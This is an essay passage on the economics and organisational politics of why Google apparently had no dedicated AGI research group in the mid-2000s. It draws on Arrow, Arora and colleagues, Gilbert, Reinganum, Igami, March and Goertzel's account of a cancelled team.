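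An inventor may also capture a smaller share of the benefit when an invention cuts costs drastically. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and competition holds its price at $10. An inventor who gets the cost down to $9 can charge manufacturers a royalty of $1 per unit. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole saving. If the invention gets the cost down to $2, the most profitable royalty may be $7, because a price of $9 attracts more customers. The inventor then collects only $7 of the $8 saving on each unit, and buyers get the other $1. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions from this kind of reasoning. AGI would be an extreme case, since it could make a wide range of intellectual work much cheaper. A small share of a huge V may still be a lot of money, but a company that multiplied V by its usual share of an invention's value would probably overestimate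 its profit.

The obvious defence is secrecy, which raises s but lowers Δp. Arrow pointed out that restricting the flow of information makes research less efficient, because each step should build on everything already known. Secrecy may also deter researchers who want to publish, and a company whose staff do publish can more easily use outside research.

### The decline of science in American companies

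Nobody can observe s directly, but economists have examined whether companies behave as if it were falling. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, linked 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 to 4,068 listed American companies, counting every article with at least one company employee as an author. They found that companies in a broad range of industries published less over time, and that the decline was clearest in high-quality articles. A significant part of the decline came from newer companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly. Large companies patented more over the same period.

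*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier draft with a smaller sample of 1,014 companies, gives the size of these changes. Among companies that published, output weighted by citations fell by about 3% a year, or by more than half between 1980 and 2007. The draft also estimates that in 1980, a company with 10% more past publications had a stock market value about 0.7% higher. By 2007, the difference was only 0.2%, while for patents it had risen from 0.7% to 1.8%. In the first half of the period, buyers also paid more to acquire companies with a record of scientific publication, but in the second half this premium almost disappeared.

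Companies might have continued their research but stopped publishing it. The draft contains some evidence against this. Secrecy should have reduced articles most in applied journals, which are closest to products, but the decline was in basic research journals. Still, a company that hid an AGI project, as some people suspected Google of doing, would look the same in these data as a company without one.

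The later paper reports no sign that science had become less useful. Inventions drew on science as much as before, and the science behind them was no older. In the investment rule, V seems to have held up while another term fell. That term may have been s, if discoveries leaked to competitors faster. It may also have been Δp, because universities and start-ups had become better sources of inventions and a company gained less by doing its own research. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of more than 6,000 American firms in which 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said that their most important new product had come from outside. They also note that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, won 41% of a well-known set of innovation awards in 1971 and only 6% in 2006. Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy an AGI rather than build one matched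 what large companies were already doing with other technologies.

### How much spillovers matter

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, traced patent citations to about 800,000 articles by employees of American listed companies from 1980 to 2015. They counted a citation in the company's own patent as internal use and a citation in another company's patent as a spillover, giving spillovers more weight the more the two companies' markets overlapped. The weighting matters because most spillovers do little harm to the company that did the research. Companies with cited research received an average of 8.6 outside citations a year, but only 3.1 after the adjustment for competition.

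Companies published more research when their own patents used it and less when rivals' patents did. These correlations can mislead, because a field that suddenly becomes promising attracts both the company's researchers and its rivals. The economists therefore used differences in research tax credits between states. A credit lowers a rival's research costs without making the field more promising, so the resulting changes in rivals' patenting give a cleaner measure of the effect of spillovers.

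With this method, the negative effect of rivals' citations was nearly twice as large as in the simple correlation. Each additional citation by a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer articles a year, and each additional internal citation with about 0.33 more. About two internal citations therefore offset three by rivals, and the estimates for stock market value gave nearly the same ratio. The economists do not claim to have shown causation. Their sample is also made up of manufacturers, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to a search company.

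Over the whole period, the rate at which rivals' patents cited corporate science rose by about 350%, against 150% for companies' own patents. Arora and colleagues roughly calculated that the net change could account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications, which leaves most of the decline to other causes. The final version by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in the *American Economic Review*, confirms the basic trade-off between internal use of research and spillovers to rivals. US businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, but only a fifth of it went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

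Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from ideas that Xerox had paid for at its Palo Alto laboratory and failed to commercialise. But the laboratory also gave Xerox the laser printer, which was close to its main business and earned back the investment, at least for a time. AGI research could have paid off for Google in a similar way if it improved search or advertising along the way to AGI. The group could have covered its costs long before 2030 if Page was right that better search led towards AI. Goertzel thought AGI needed quite different work, in which case Google would have had fewer internal uses to make up for the ideas it lost to other companies.

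The number of competitors also affects how quickly others catch up after a discovery. Xerox could patent a whole range of photocopying techniques around 1950 because hardly anyone else was interested. After IBM researchers in Zurich published their discovery of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, other laboratories made further important discoveries within months. AGI research in 2007 was more like photocopying, because few people worked on it and almost none of them were at large companies. An early start might have given Google a lead of several years, although a public success would have attracted competitors and shortened that lead.

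Corporate research has declined since 1980, but it has grown at other times. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studies the 1920s and 1930s, when some American companies began to invest in basic science because inventions increasingly depended on science that American universities were not yet good at. The investment seems to have paid off. Large companies in concentrated industries were especially likely to invest, since they could keep more of the benefit. Some of the same conditions held for AGI in 2006, when it was a marginal subject at universities and Google was large enough to use many of the results itself.

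### Objections to the calculation

Nobody in 2007 had the numbers needed to apply the rule. A value of $10 trillion for AGI is as easy to defend as $1 trillion, and it lowers the break-even figure at 12% from 0.38% to 0.038%. A manager could not have determined from the evidence available at the time which of these was closer to the true figure for Δp × s. Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot judge a piece of information in advance may go by the average value of similar information in the past. For AGI, the past consisted of about fifty years of research without success, which was a reason for caution but could not show how close the next attempt would come. An advocate can justify almost any project by choosing a large enough V, and a sceptic can reject it by choosing a later date. The calculation is still useful for finding out what two people disagree about, as with Silverstein and Norvig.

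Estimating V also requires assuming that today's markets will survive. The total wages of everyone whose work AGI could do would be a poor estimate, because the price of that work would fall if AGI did it cheaply. Google's own revenue would be at risk, because advertisers might pay less to reach people if software chose what those people bought. A government might also tax or take control of a technology this important. Such changes could make s × V much smaller than the company expected, or larger if one company controlled the technology, and a discount rate does not capture either possibility.

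The rule also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose that Google keeps 5% of the value, that its group raises the chance of AGI by ten percentage points, and that nobody else would build it. At a 12% discount rate, Google's expected gain is worth about $369 million today, or $86 million after paying for the research. If the same AGI caused $1.5 trillion of damage to others, through accidents, misuse or lost livelihoods, the expected loss to society as a whole would be about $4 billion. Google would still come out ahead if it paid for none of the damage, but paying for even 1% would turn its expected gain into a loss. Companies do more research than is best for everyone when they don't pay for the harm, while spillovers lead them to do less, and in 2007 nobody could say which effect would be larger for AGI.

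## Does a profitable monopoly have more or less reason to invest?

A company that already makes a lot of money can lose some of it to a new technology, even one that it develops itself. Google depended on advertising in 2006, and a machine that answered questions might have drawn people away from the pages where the advertisements appeared. Economists have long disagreed about whether such a company has more or less reason than a newcomer to pay for research. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the first half of the twentieth century that large firms offer research a more stable base. Arrow argued nearly the opposite in 1962. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed later models and concluded that each gives clear predictions, but for different kinds of market and invention.

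The same hypothetical numbers can produce both results. A monopolist, the incumbent, earns 100 from its present product, while another company, the entrant, earns nothing in this market. A new technology is available to whichever company pays for the research, and the winner can keep everyone else from using it.

| Who gets the new technology | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
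| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 130 | 0 |
| The entrant | 40 | 70 |

### The replacement effect

If no entrant is in sight, the incumbent compares the 130 it would earn with the technology to the 100 it earns anyway. It gains 30, so it should spend no more than 30 on the research. An outsider with no existing profit would gain 70 and could spend up to 70. The incumbent therefore has less than half as much reason to invest, even though it would earn more with the technology than the outsider would. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of the incumbent's new profit only replaces its old profit.

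Arrow proved the result for inventions that lower production costs. As the invention gets better, the difference between an outsider's gain and the monopolist's gain grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit, and then stays constant. As a proportion of the gains, the difference shrinks. If the invention is so good that the old product can't compete with it at all, any owner earns the same profit from it. With an old profit of 100 and a new profit of 130, an outsider gains 130 and the monopolist gains 30. With a new profit of 1,000, they gain 1,000 and 900.

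An AGI that could do most intellectual work would be closer to the second case. So fear for Google's search revenue doesn't explain well why it had no AGI group, at least if its managers expected AGI to be worth many times as much as search. That fear better explains why a company might hesitate over an AI product that does about the same job as its search engine and earns about as much.

An incumbent can also keep selling the old product alongside the new one. Gilbert describes a 1998 model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which a monopolist uses the two products to separate customers who will pay a lot from those who won't, and can gain more than a newcomer that sells only the new product. If both products together brought our incumbent 180 instead of 130, it would gain 80, more than the outsider's 70. For a search company, much would depend on whether people who use an AI system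 still run the searches that carry advertisements.

Improving the existing product causes no such conflict. A method that saves a cent per unit is worth most to the company that makes the most units, and a program that chooses better ads is worth most to the company that shows the most ads. The profit motive therefore led Google to hire AI specialists to improve search, but gave it little reason to have them build a substitute.

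Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He added that a temporary monopoly, which cannot keep out new firms that have their own inventions, should be treated as closer to competition. Google is arguably in that position, since a user can try another search engine in seconds.

### Pre-emption

Now suppose an entrant is about to get the technology, so the incumbent can no longer expect to keep earning 100. The incumbent will earn 130 if it gets the technology and 40 if the entrant does, so getting it is worth 90 to the incumbent. The entrant will pay at most 70, so the incumbent should outbid it. Investing to keep a technology from a rival is called pre-emption. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this result in 1982, using a model in which the company that spends the most on research is certain to win the patent, as the highest bidder wins an auction.

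Let M be the incumbent's profit if it gets the technology, and let I and E be the incumbent's and the entrant's profits if the entrant gets it. The incumbent bids up to M − I and the entrant up to E. The incumbent therefore wins if

M − I > E, which is the same as M > I + E

In words, a monopoly with the new technology has to earn more than the two competing firms would earn between them. In the example, the monopoly earns 130, while the two firms would earn 40 + 70 = 110. The condition usually holds, because competition lowers prices and so reduces total profit in the market.

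The condition fails if the entrant can do something with the technology that the incumbent can't. Suppose the entrant would earn 100, perhaps because it could reach customers who distrust the incumbent, and the incumbent would still earn 40, for a total of 140. The incumbent would still bid no more than 90, but the entrant could bid 100. If the new technology made the old one worthless, the entrant would earn 130 and the incumbent nothing, so each would bid 130 and neither would have an advantage.

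Even where the condition holds, pre-emption works only if winning one patent keeps rivals out of the market, and AGI research offers no such patent. If two start-ups were following independent approaches and the incumbent had to spend 70 to beat each, it would spend 140 to protect a profit of 130, and would do better to let them in. Google could hardly have secured its position by being first with one approach to AGI if a dozen others might also have worked.

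The incumbent can also let another company do the research and buy the result. An entrant with the technology earns 70 by competing, while the incumbent would pay up to 90 to have it exclusively, so a sale at any price between those figures makes both better off. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if companies can sell patent rights to one another, entrants that are more efficient at research always win the race. This is an economic argument for Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy an AGI rather than build it, and it would hold even if Google's culture suited AGI research.

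But a government may forbid the purchase. According to Gilbert, the US competition authorities challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited the effect on innovation in 41 of them.

### Uncertainty about the rival

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent knows that the entrant will succeed unless the incumbent spends more. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, assumed instead that spending raises a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment but never guarantees it. Gilbert traces her result directly to the replacement effect. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until someone succeeds, and its own success would end that profit too.

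A much simpler calculation shows the effect. Let q be the chance that the entrant gets the technology if the incumbent doesn't. Without the technology, the incumbent earns 100 if the entrant also fails and 40 if the entrant succeeds, so it expects 100 − 60q. With the technology, it earns 130, a gain of 30 + 60q. If the technology would make the old product worthless, the 40 becomes 0 and the gain rises to 30 + 100q.

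| Chance that the entrant succeeds (q) | Incumbent's gain if the old product survives (entrant's gain: 70) | Incumbent's gain if the old product becomes worthless (entrant's gain: 130) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 36 | 40 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 |
| 90% | 84 | 120 |
| 100% | 90 | 130 |

If the old product survives, the incumbent has more to gain than the entrant when it thinks the entrant's chance of success is above two in three. If the old product becomes worthless, the incumbent has less to gain unless the entrant is certain to succeed, in which case their gains are equal. In Reinganum's full model, which works out both companies' spending together, the incumbent also invests less than its challenger when the invention makes the old technology obsolete.

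Reinganum (1984), in a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, concluded that the incumbent would patent the innovation "less often than not", so lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than their analysis suggested. In 1985 she extended the model to a series of inventions, each displacing the last. In this model, the winner of each round becomes the incumbent and invests less than its challengers in the next.

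This result does not cover every invention. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct plausible examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the old business would survive the new technology, and in 2006 nobody could say whether a search engine would survive AGI.

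Reinganum also assumed that past research gives a company no lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that nobody can pull ahead in such a contest, so pre-emption is impossible. Models without uncertainty are at the other extreme. In them, a tiny advantage lets the leader act as a monopolist and still keep its rival out. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays ahead by blocking the wind for the boats behind it.

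Real research falls in between, and a lead can either increase or reduce a company's research. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, a company with a large stock of knowledge may cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, while the company behind spends more to catch up. Google's data, computers and AI staff might have discouraged small rivals from trying, but they might also have made its managers feel that they could safely wait.

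### Serving existing customers first

The managers in these models know what they stand to gain and lose. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) describes how good managers go wrong without making any such calculation. Christensen wanted to know why the best companies can fail. He studied the hard disk industry because new generations come along quickly, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies.

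In his account, managers put money and good engineers into whatever their most important customers ask for. A new kind of product often starts out worse by those customers' standards and sells only in a small market with low profits. Companies that made 14-inch drives, for example, supplied mainframe builders, who wanted more storage. The early 8-inch drives held less and suited minicomputers, so a sensible manager at an established drive maker had little reason to invest in them. New companies improved the small drives until the mainframe builders wanted them too. By then the established companies were years behind, and their dilemma was that they had fallen behind by doing what had made them successful.

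In Arrow's account, an incumbent may be right to hold back, whereas in Christensen's it would have invested earlier if its managers had seen what was coming. Google in 2006 fits Christensen's description in one respect, because its advertisers were paying for clicks and none was asking for general intelligence. But his theory concerns products that already have customers. Nobody was selling AGI, even to a small market, so Google had no growing group of customers to overlook.

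The theory became far better known than the evidence for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* found that scholars had seldom tested whether it was valid or applied generally, and that Christensen's initial research rested mainly on hard disks. Christensen complained that people twisted the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Scholars have not agreed on its meaning. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on the theory, listed the unresolved issues, and offered another definition.

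### What held back the disk makers

Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, used the same industry to measure how much of the established companies' delay came from the replacement effect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), a draft of the study, uses data on 178 firms over 23 years from DISK/TREND Reports, an annual series on the industry. Across four changes of disk size, only about half of the established companies ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

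Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and then estimated what the drives cost to make. From these estimates he calculated each firm's yearly profit for any number of competitors. He then modelled the choices firms faced each year. A maker of old drives could leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to start making new drives, and it tried to foresee what its rivals would do. Igami looked for the one-off costs that best explained the choices firms actually made.

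With the estimated model, he could remove one motive at a time. He measured the delay by comparing the percentages of incumbents and entrants that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period. The draft gives these results:

| Version of the model | Incumbents' lag behind entrants, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the effect on their old sales | 5.3 |
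| Firms ignore their influence on rivals' decisions | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same one-off cost | 51.7 |

About half of the incumbents' lag disappears if they ignore the effect on sales of their existing products. The published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), raises the estimate to at least 57%. Pre-emption sped incumbents up, as Gilbert and Newbery would expect, but not enough to cancel the replacement effect.

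The estimated costs count against the idea that established companies are simply bad at change. In the draft, adopting the new drives cost an incumbent less than half of what it cost an entrant. But the entrant's figure includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which a firm could recover by selling the business, so entrants may still have been better at the innovation itself. Igami inferred that a reasonable wish to protect old profits could explain much of what earlier researchers had blamed on sluggish organisations.

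To remove the replacement effect, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and the other free to develop new ones. The second firm resembles a dedicated AGI group fully protected from the rest of the company. Such a group would move faster because it could ignore the damage to the old product, but the company's owners would still suffer that damage. That gives them a financial reason to limit the group's independence, whatever they think of its research.

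The result may not apply well to AGI. Igami studied when disk makers brought the next drive to market, and they already knew what it would look like because they shared a technical plan for the industry. Researchers in 2006 didn't know how to build an AGI. The study is therefore better evidence about why a company might delay an AI product than about why it might not start the research. It also covers only one industry, and in the draft Igami could not give standard errors for the one-off costs, so the precision of those estimates is hard to judge.

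### What this predicts for a search company

In 2006 Google faced only small, poorly funded AGI projects, and its managers had no reason to think any of them would soon take its users. In the example's terms, q was close to zero, and the gain from a substitute for search was close to 30.

The gain could even have been negative. Suppose direct answers left less room for advertisements, so the new product would earn the incumbent 90 instead of 100. With no rival, the company would lose 10 by switching, even if the research cost nothing. If a rival were about to launch the same product and leave the incumbent with 40, launching first would be worth 50. The threat of a rival could therefore lead managers to rush to build a product they had turned down a year earlier, even if neither the technology nor their opinion of it had changed.

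The size of the incumbent's late effort depends on how quickly its old business would shrink. The incumbent can't regain its monopoly once a rival has launched if nobody can keep others from using the technology. Suppose it would earn a profit of 55 by matching the rival. Catching up is worth only 15 if the incumbent would otherwise still earn 40, but the full 55 if users would otherwise abandon the old product completely.

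Some incumbents will wait too long to invest. In Igami's model, the yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt the new drives rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and there was too little profit left for another firm.

An entrant can also take advantage of an incumbent that waits for a credible threat. In *Disruptive Timing*, a recent model of this kind of contest, the entrant chooses when to enter, and can sometimes delay or prevent the incumbent's response by entering early or holding back. For example, a start-up that looks like a harmless research project might work for years before a search company reacts.

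A search company would therefore be expected to spend heavily on AI that improves search and little on anything that might replace search, until a rival looks able to take its users. It would then spend heavily and quickly on a replacement, even one that earns less than search. The obvious test is Google's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is harder to explain this way, because no rival was then close to replacing search with AI.

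## Why would managers and engineers resist a separate AGI group?

Even when an AGI group would be a good investment for shareholders, the managers who would have to defend its budget and the engineers who would have to staff it may not want it. Managers answer for their own department's results, and engineers want work that leads to a promotion. Google's research managers also had a reasoned objection to separate laboratories on any subject.

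### Google's hybrid model

In February 2006 Norvig wrote on the company's research blog that Google Research was nothing like the stereotype of a laboratory, where a company hides its Ph.D.s from "the engineers who do the real work". His researchers sat beside the engineers. Some were launching projects that week and wearing pagers, while others were working on goals for 2020. He did not say what those goals were, but the arrangement evidently allowed some long projects.

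Google hardly distinguished programmers from computer scientists, even in name. On its June 2006 recruiting page, it introduced itself as an engineering company and said of both groups that "we just call them engineers". It gave applicants the reason to join that search was far from solved, and it listed artificial intelligence as one of nine fields that a good search engine needs.

*Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes Google's system for research in full. The goal was to bring practical benefits to users "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day. They rarely built elaborate prototypes, because these delay the launch of better services. The same people typically explored an idea, wrote the software and helped to run the resulting service. Google's research team also ran large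 production systems. In a blog post of the same name, Welsh (2012) took the main point to be that most research at Google happened in the daily work of building products.

Google had good reasons to work this way. A separate laboratory has to hand its inventions to engineers who didn't help create them, and the handover often fails, as it did with much of the work of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Spector and colleagues wanted to minimize or eliminate this handover. Their researchers could also use Google's computers and internal services from the start and test ideas on real users, at a scale few other laboratories could match. For example, a small research team built Google Translate and then kept improving it as a live service.

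An AGI group would have gained much less from this system, because a half-built general intelligence has no users to learn from and no service to run. Spector and colleagues said their model still allowed long-term research. They tried to "factorize" long projects into shorter steps with measurable results, each of which might have commercial value. Translation divides up well because each added language and each improvement in quality is useful by itself. Such steps are much harder to find in the requirements for AGI that Norvig listed in 2007. The first was a way of reasoning about objects under uncertainty, and a team could work on that for five years and make real progress without having anything to launch.

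The paper also lists five patterns that research at Google followed, and in all five the research serves a product. In the most common one, a product team solves a new problem to reach its own goals. In another, engineers give a project more time by passing it to the research group, as they did with YouTube's recommendations.

Spector and colleagues admitted that their model might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. They compared it to hill climbing, in which a climber always takes the next step upwards. The climber can reach the highest peak if it is on the same slope, but may otherwise get stuck on top of a small hill. They also thought that the model probably favoured incremental research, and that researchers who worked so close to products could easily miss new developments elsewhere. Their remedies included visiting academics, interns and a few more radical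 projects, such as self-driving cars.

The car project shows that Google would pay for ambitious research with a distant return. But executives could picture the product and its customers, and engineers could measure how well a car drove. AGI had neither advantage. Google's research leaders may also have wanted AI that worked with people, rather than an AGI that would work by itself. In a talk, Alfred Spector spoke of "hybrid, not artificial intelligence" and said that Google looked for problems that people and computers could solve together, according to a blogger's report, *Cutting edge computing science research for the real world* (2010).

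If Page was right that better search would lead to AI step by step, the hybrid model was sensible, and a separate group would have taken good people away from that work. The managers' resistance was a mistake only if AGI needed one of those large leaps.

### Why organisations favour quick results

Google's preference for work with visible results is common among organisations. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) explains how this preference can arise without anyone choosing it. The paper distinguishes exploration of new possibilities, such as experiments, risk-taking and basic research, from exploitation of what an organisation already knows, such as refining a product or making it more efficiently. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same people and money.

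The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often benefit a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work. An engineer who adjusts an advertising program can learn within days whether it earns more, while a researcher who tries a new theory of learning may wait years for an answer and still not know whether the theory or the experiment was at fault. Organisations learn from results, so they improve faster at work that produces results quickly.

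The advantage then grows, because performance depends on both an activity's potential and the organisation's skill at it. Suppose product work has a potential value of 100 and a company has mastered 80% of the necessary skills, so the work yields 80. AGI research has a potential value of 1,000, but the company has mastered only 2% of the necessary skills, so the research yields 20. A manager who compares this year's results chooses product work, and the practice raises the company's skill at it to 85%. The next comparison is 85 against 20. Each year the company gets better at the less valuable activity, which makes AGI research look like a worse use of money. March warned that such learning could be effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run.

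He also described theories in which organisations search for alternatives mainly when their results fall below a target. Google's revenue had just risen by 73% in a year. A company growing that fast has little reason to question its methods, even if it has plenty of money to look for alternatives.

### Hiring, promotion and yearly budgets

March observed that organisations often choose between exploration and exploitation implicitly, through their targets and incentive systems. Ordinary decisions about staff and money could have kept AGI research out of Google without anyone explicitly rejecting it.

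The resistance starts with hiring, because interviewers look for skills they use and know how to judge, as Goertzel's friend found at Google. A company that hires people mainly for their programming skill will have few employees who would propose an AGI group, and few who could tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Those who did join had reasons to work on something other than AGI. Spector and colleagues noted that many projects at Google could directly affect billions of users, and that this influenced how researchers spent their time. They wanted researchers to have an effect through products, academic work or both. Someone who spent five years on AGI might end up with neither a product nor a well-regarded paper.

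A risky project is also a bigger gamble for its manager than for the company. Suppose a company can fund 100 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of earning 100 times its cost. On average, each project returns five times its cost. The company can expect about five successes, and the chance that all 100 fail is only 0.6%. But the manager of any one project has a 95% chance of failing. The self-insurance that Arrow described protects shareholders but not a manager whose career depends on one project, unless the company also rewards good attempts that fail.

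Spector and colleagues counted a useful negative result as an achievement, but observed that producing one takes much more effort than showing that an idea is feasible. In AGI research, senior managers would have struggled to tell an informative failure from five wasted years, because few of them knew the field and its researchers disagreed about what counted as progress.

Yearly budgets are another obstacle because a long project has to win approval every year. If an AGI group had a 90% chance of keeping its money each year, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten annual reviews and a 9% chance of surviving the 23 years until Norvig's half-joking date of 2030. Each decision to cancel could look reasonable, because there would always be a project with a more certain return. Google's research managers were also proud of their willingness to change course. Spector and colleagues cited Google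 Health, a long-term service already open to the public, as work they had been "unafraid to refocus" when it did not seem to be succeeding.

### What separation protects

March used a computer simulation to study what happens to unusual opinions in an organisation. The simulated organisation had 50 members, and its reality consisted of 30 facts, each with two possible values. Each member began with a random belief, or none, about each fact. The organisation also had official beliefs, the "code", which started neutral. In each period, members adopted the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code moved towards the majority view among members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning speeds.

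Everyone eventually believed the same things, some of them false. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members were slow to adopt the official beliefs, and it knew the most when those beliefs were also quickly updated from the members' own. Official beliefs can be corrected only by learning from people who disagree with them. If the official belief stays the same and each dissenter has a 90% chance of giving in during each period, one dissenter in a thousand is left after three periods. If the chance is 10%, about 73% are left, and the organisation has more time to discover that they are right.

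This is an argument for separating an AGI group from the rest of the company, because researchers who work with product engineers every day are likely to absorb the engineers' opinion of what is worth doing. But in the simulation, slow conformity helps most when the organisation learns quickly from its dissenters. Unusual ideas may survive for decades in a laboratory in another city without anyone at headquarters adopting them. Google's hybrid model helped the company learn from its researchers but did little to keep them from conforming.

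In March's simulation, the members of an organisation cannot check their beliefs against reality and can only copy one another. This is a poor model of Google's search engineers, who could settle an argument with an experiment on live users. It fits the question of AGI better, because no experiment available in 2006 could show who was right, and the prevailing opinion in the company counted for more.

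### The low standing of AGI

That opinion was generally unfavourable among AI researchers. Silverstein had cited the failed predictions of the 1960s when he said human-level AI was centuries away. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel recalls that AGI was until quite recently "an obscure little corner of science and nobody really believed in it", and says he asked hundreds of sources for money over the decades. He is not a neutral source, because he was explaining why he had accepted research money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a shortage of other funders was part of his defence. Still, his description is consistent with how few companies were willing to fund such work.

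AGI's low standing among researchers makes a group harder to start even if an executive wants one. The executive will probably ask the company's AI specialists for advice, and they may regard the subject as an embarrassment. They may also take the name as a criticism, since calling one group's work "general" implies that everyone else's is narrow. Recruits have to consider what their next employer will think. Experience in machine translation at Google could earn a specialist respect at other laboratories, which might not have taken work on AGI seriously.

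People who distrust a field tend to ask it for practical results early. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI, with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. According to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky argued that a team with unique insights into AGI ought to be able to produce something commercially useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. This would bring in money and prestige and test whether the team was any good. Tallinn compared the demand to requiring that a cure for a terminal disease have some other application as well.

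Karnofsky's test is reasonable for an outsider who can't judge the research directly, and a Google manager would have been in much the same position. But it favours approaches that happen to have early uses. If a team passes it, the company may also want more of the by-product and lose interest in the original goal.

### The case of Moshe Looks

Google seems to have approved a small AGI team despite all this and then cancelled it. Moshe Looks, who had once worked for Goertzel, joined Google in 2007. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Moshe Looks*, lists his research subjects there as AGI and program induction, in which a computer works out a program, usually from examples of what the program should do.

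By 2011, some people outside the company believed he had a team. In the conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn called him "the lead AGI developer at Google". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the same conversation that Google or Facebook might change everyone's understanding of intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, "which actually is working on AGI". Others in the same circles understood that the work was only related to AGI and that nobody at Google was yet trying to build one. In October 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, doubted that Google had an AGI team.

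Goertzel gave an explanation the following January, after visiting the company again. He wrote in an email to Epstein that Google had recently given Looks permission to hire 10 to 15 people for an AGI team that Looks would lead (Goertzel, 2013, *Google / Kurzweil*). Looks hired two people. When he found a third, the person who processed new hires stopped answering his emails. After asking further, he eventually learned that Google had cancelled the project. One of his two recruits had to move to other work.

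According to Goertzel, Page authorised the team but then became distracted, and people who cared less about AI took the money for something else. He wrote that Page was enthusiastic about AI but nobody else with high or middle-level power at Google cared much about it. If this is accurate, the team had a stated goal and a leader, but nobody to protect it once Page was distracted. The cancellation also came too early to be a judgement on the research. At Google's 2006 rate of research spending per employee, fifteen people would have cost about $5 million a year, so the company almost certainly didn't need the savings.

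This is one man's account of what happened to a friend, and Goertzel said he had combined comments from several people at Google. He was also writing to a man who had funded his research, and the same email mentions work he lacked money for. Google may have had reasons for the decision that Looks never heard. The email comes from unofficial copies of the government's files on Epstein. A November 2025 law ordered the release of these files, as officials told Congress in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026). One website hosting the email places it in the eleventh set of documents in that release. Goertzel has since acknowledged his released emails with Epstein in general, without mentioning this one.

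The dates leave some doubt about when the team existed. If Google approved the team shortly before January 2013, Tallinn's description of 2011 probably refers to research that Looks was doing alone or with a few colleagues. Muehlhauser could then have been right in 2012 that there was no team, either because it hadn't started or because it had already ended.

The same email describes how the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, a newcomer to Google, hoped to avoid this fate. Google had just let him gather five to ten researchers to work on programs that understand language. Goertzel believed that Kurzweil's friendship with Page and his public reputation would protect him, but that he would first have to do something useful for Google. Kurzweil was therefore willing to use whatever kind of AI worked best and return to the ideas in his own book later. Goertzel planned to follow the same route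 by showing Google that his software could turn sentences into logical relationships and connect them to the company's database of facts, which would help it annotate web pages. Both men had accepted Karnofsky's test, and both risked never getting to the work they had put off.

### Reputation and legal risk

A large company has customers and a brand to lose, and it is an attractive target for lawsuits because it can afford to pay damages. A start-up has much less at stake. This difference is a common explanation for why large companies are cautious about AI, and it may help explain why Google later held back its chatbots.

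It explains much less about why Google had no AGI group in 2006, when the main danger to its reputation was ridicule. By the earlier estimate, a group of fifty would have cost about $17 million a year. Suppose it also had a 5% chance each year of causing a scandal. The scandal would have to cost $340 million, or 11% of Google's 2006 profit, for the expected damage to equal the cost of the group. A flawed product with hundreds of millions of users could do that much harm, but a few researchers with an unfinished program probably could not.

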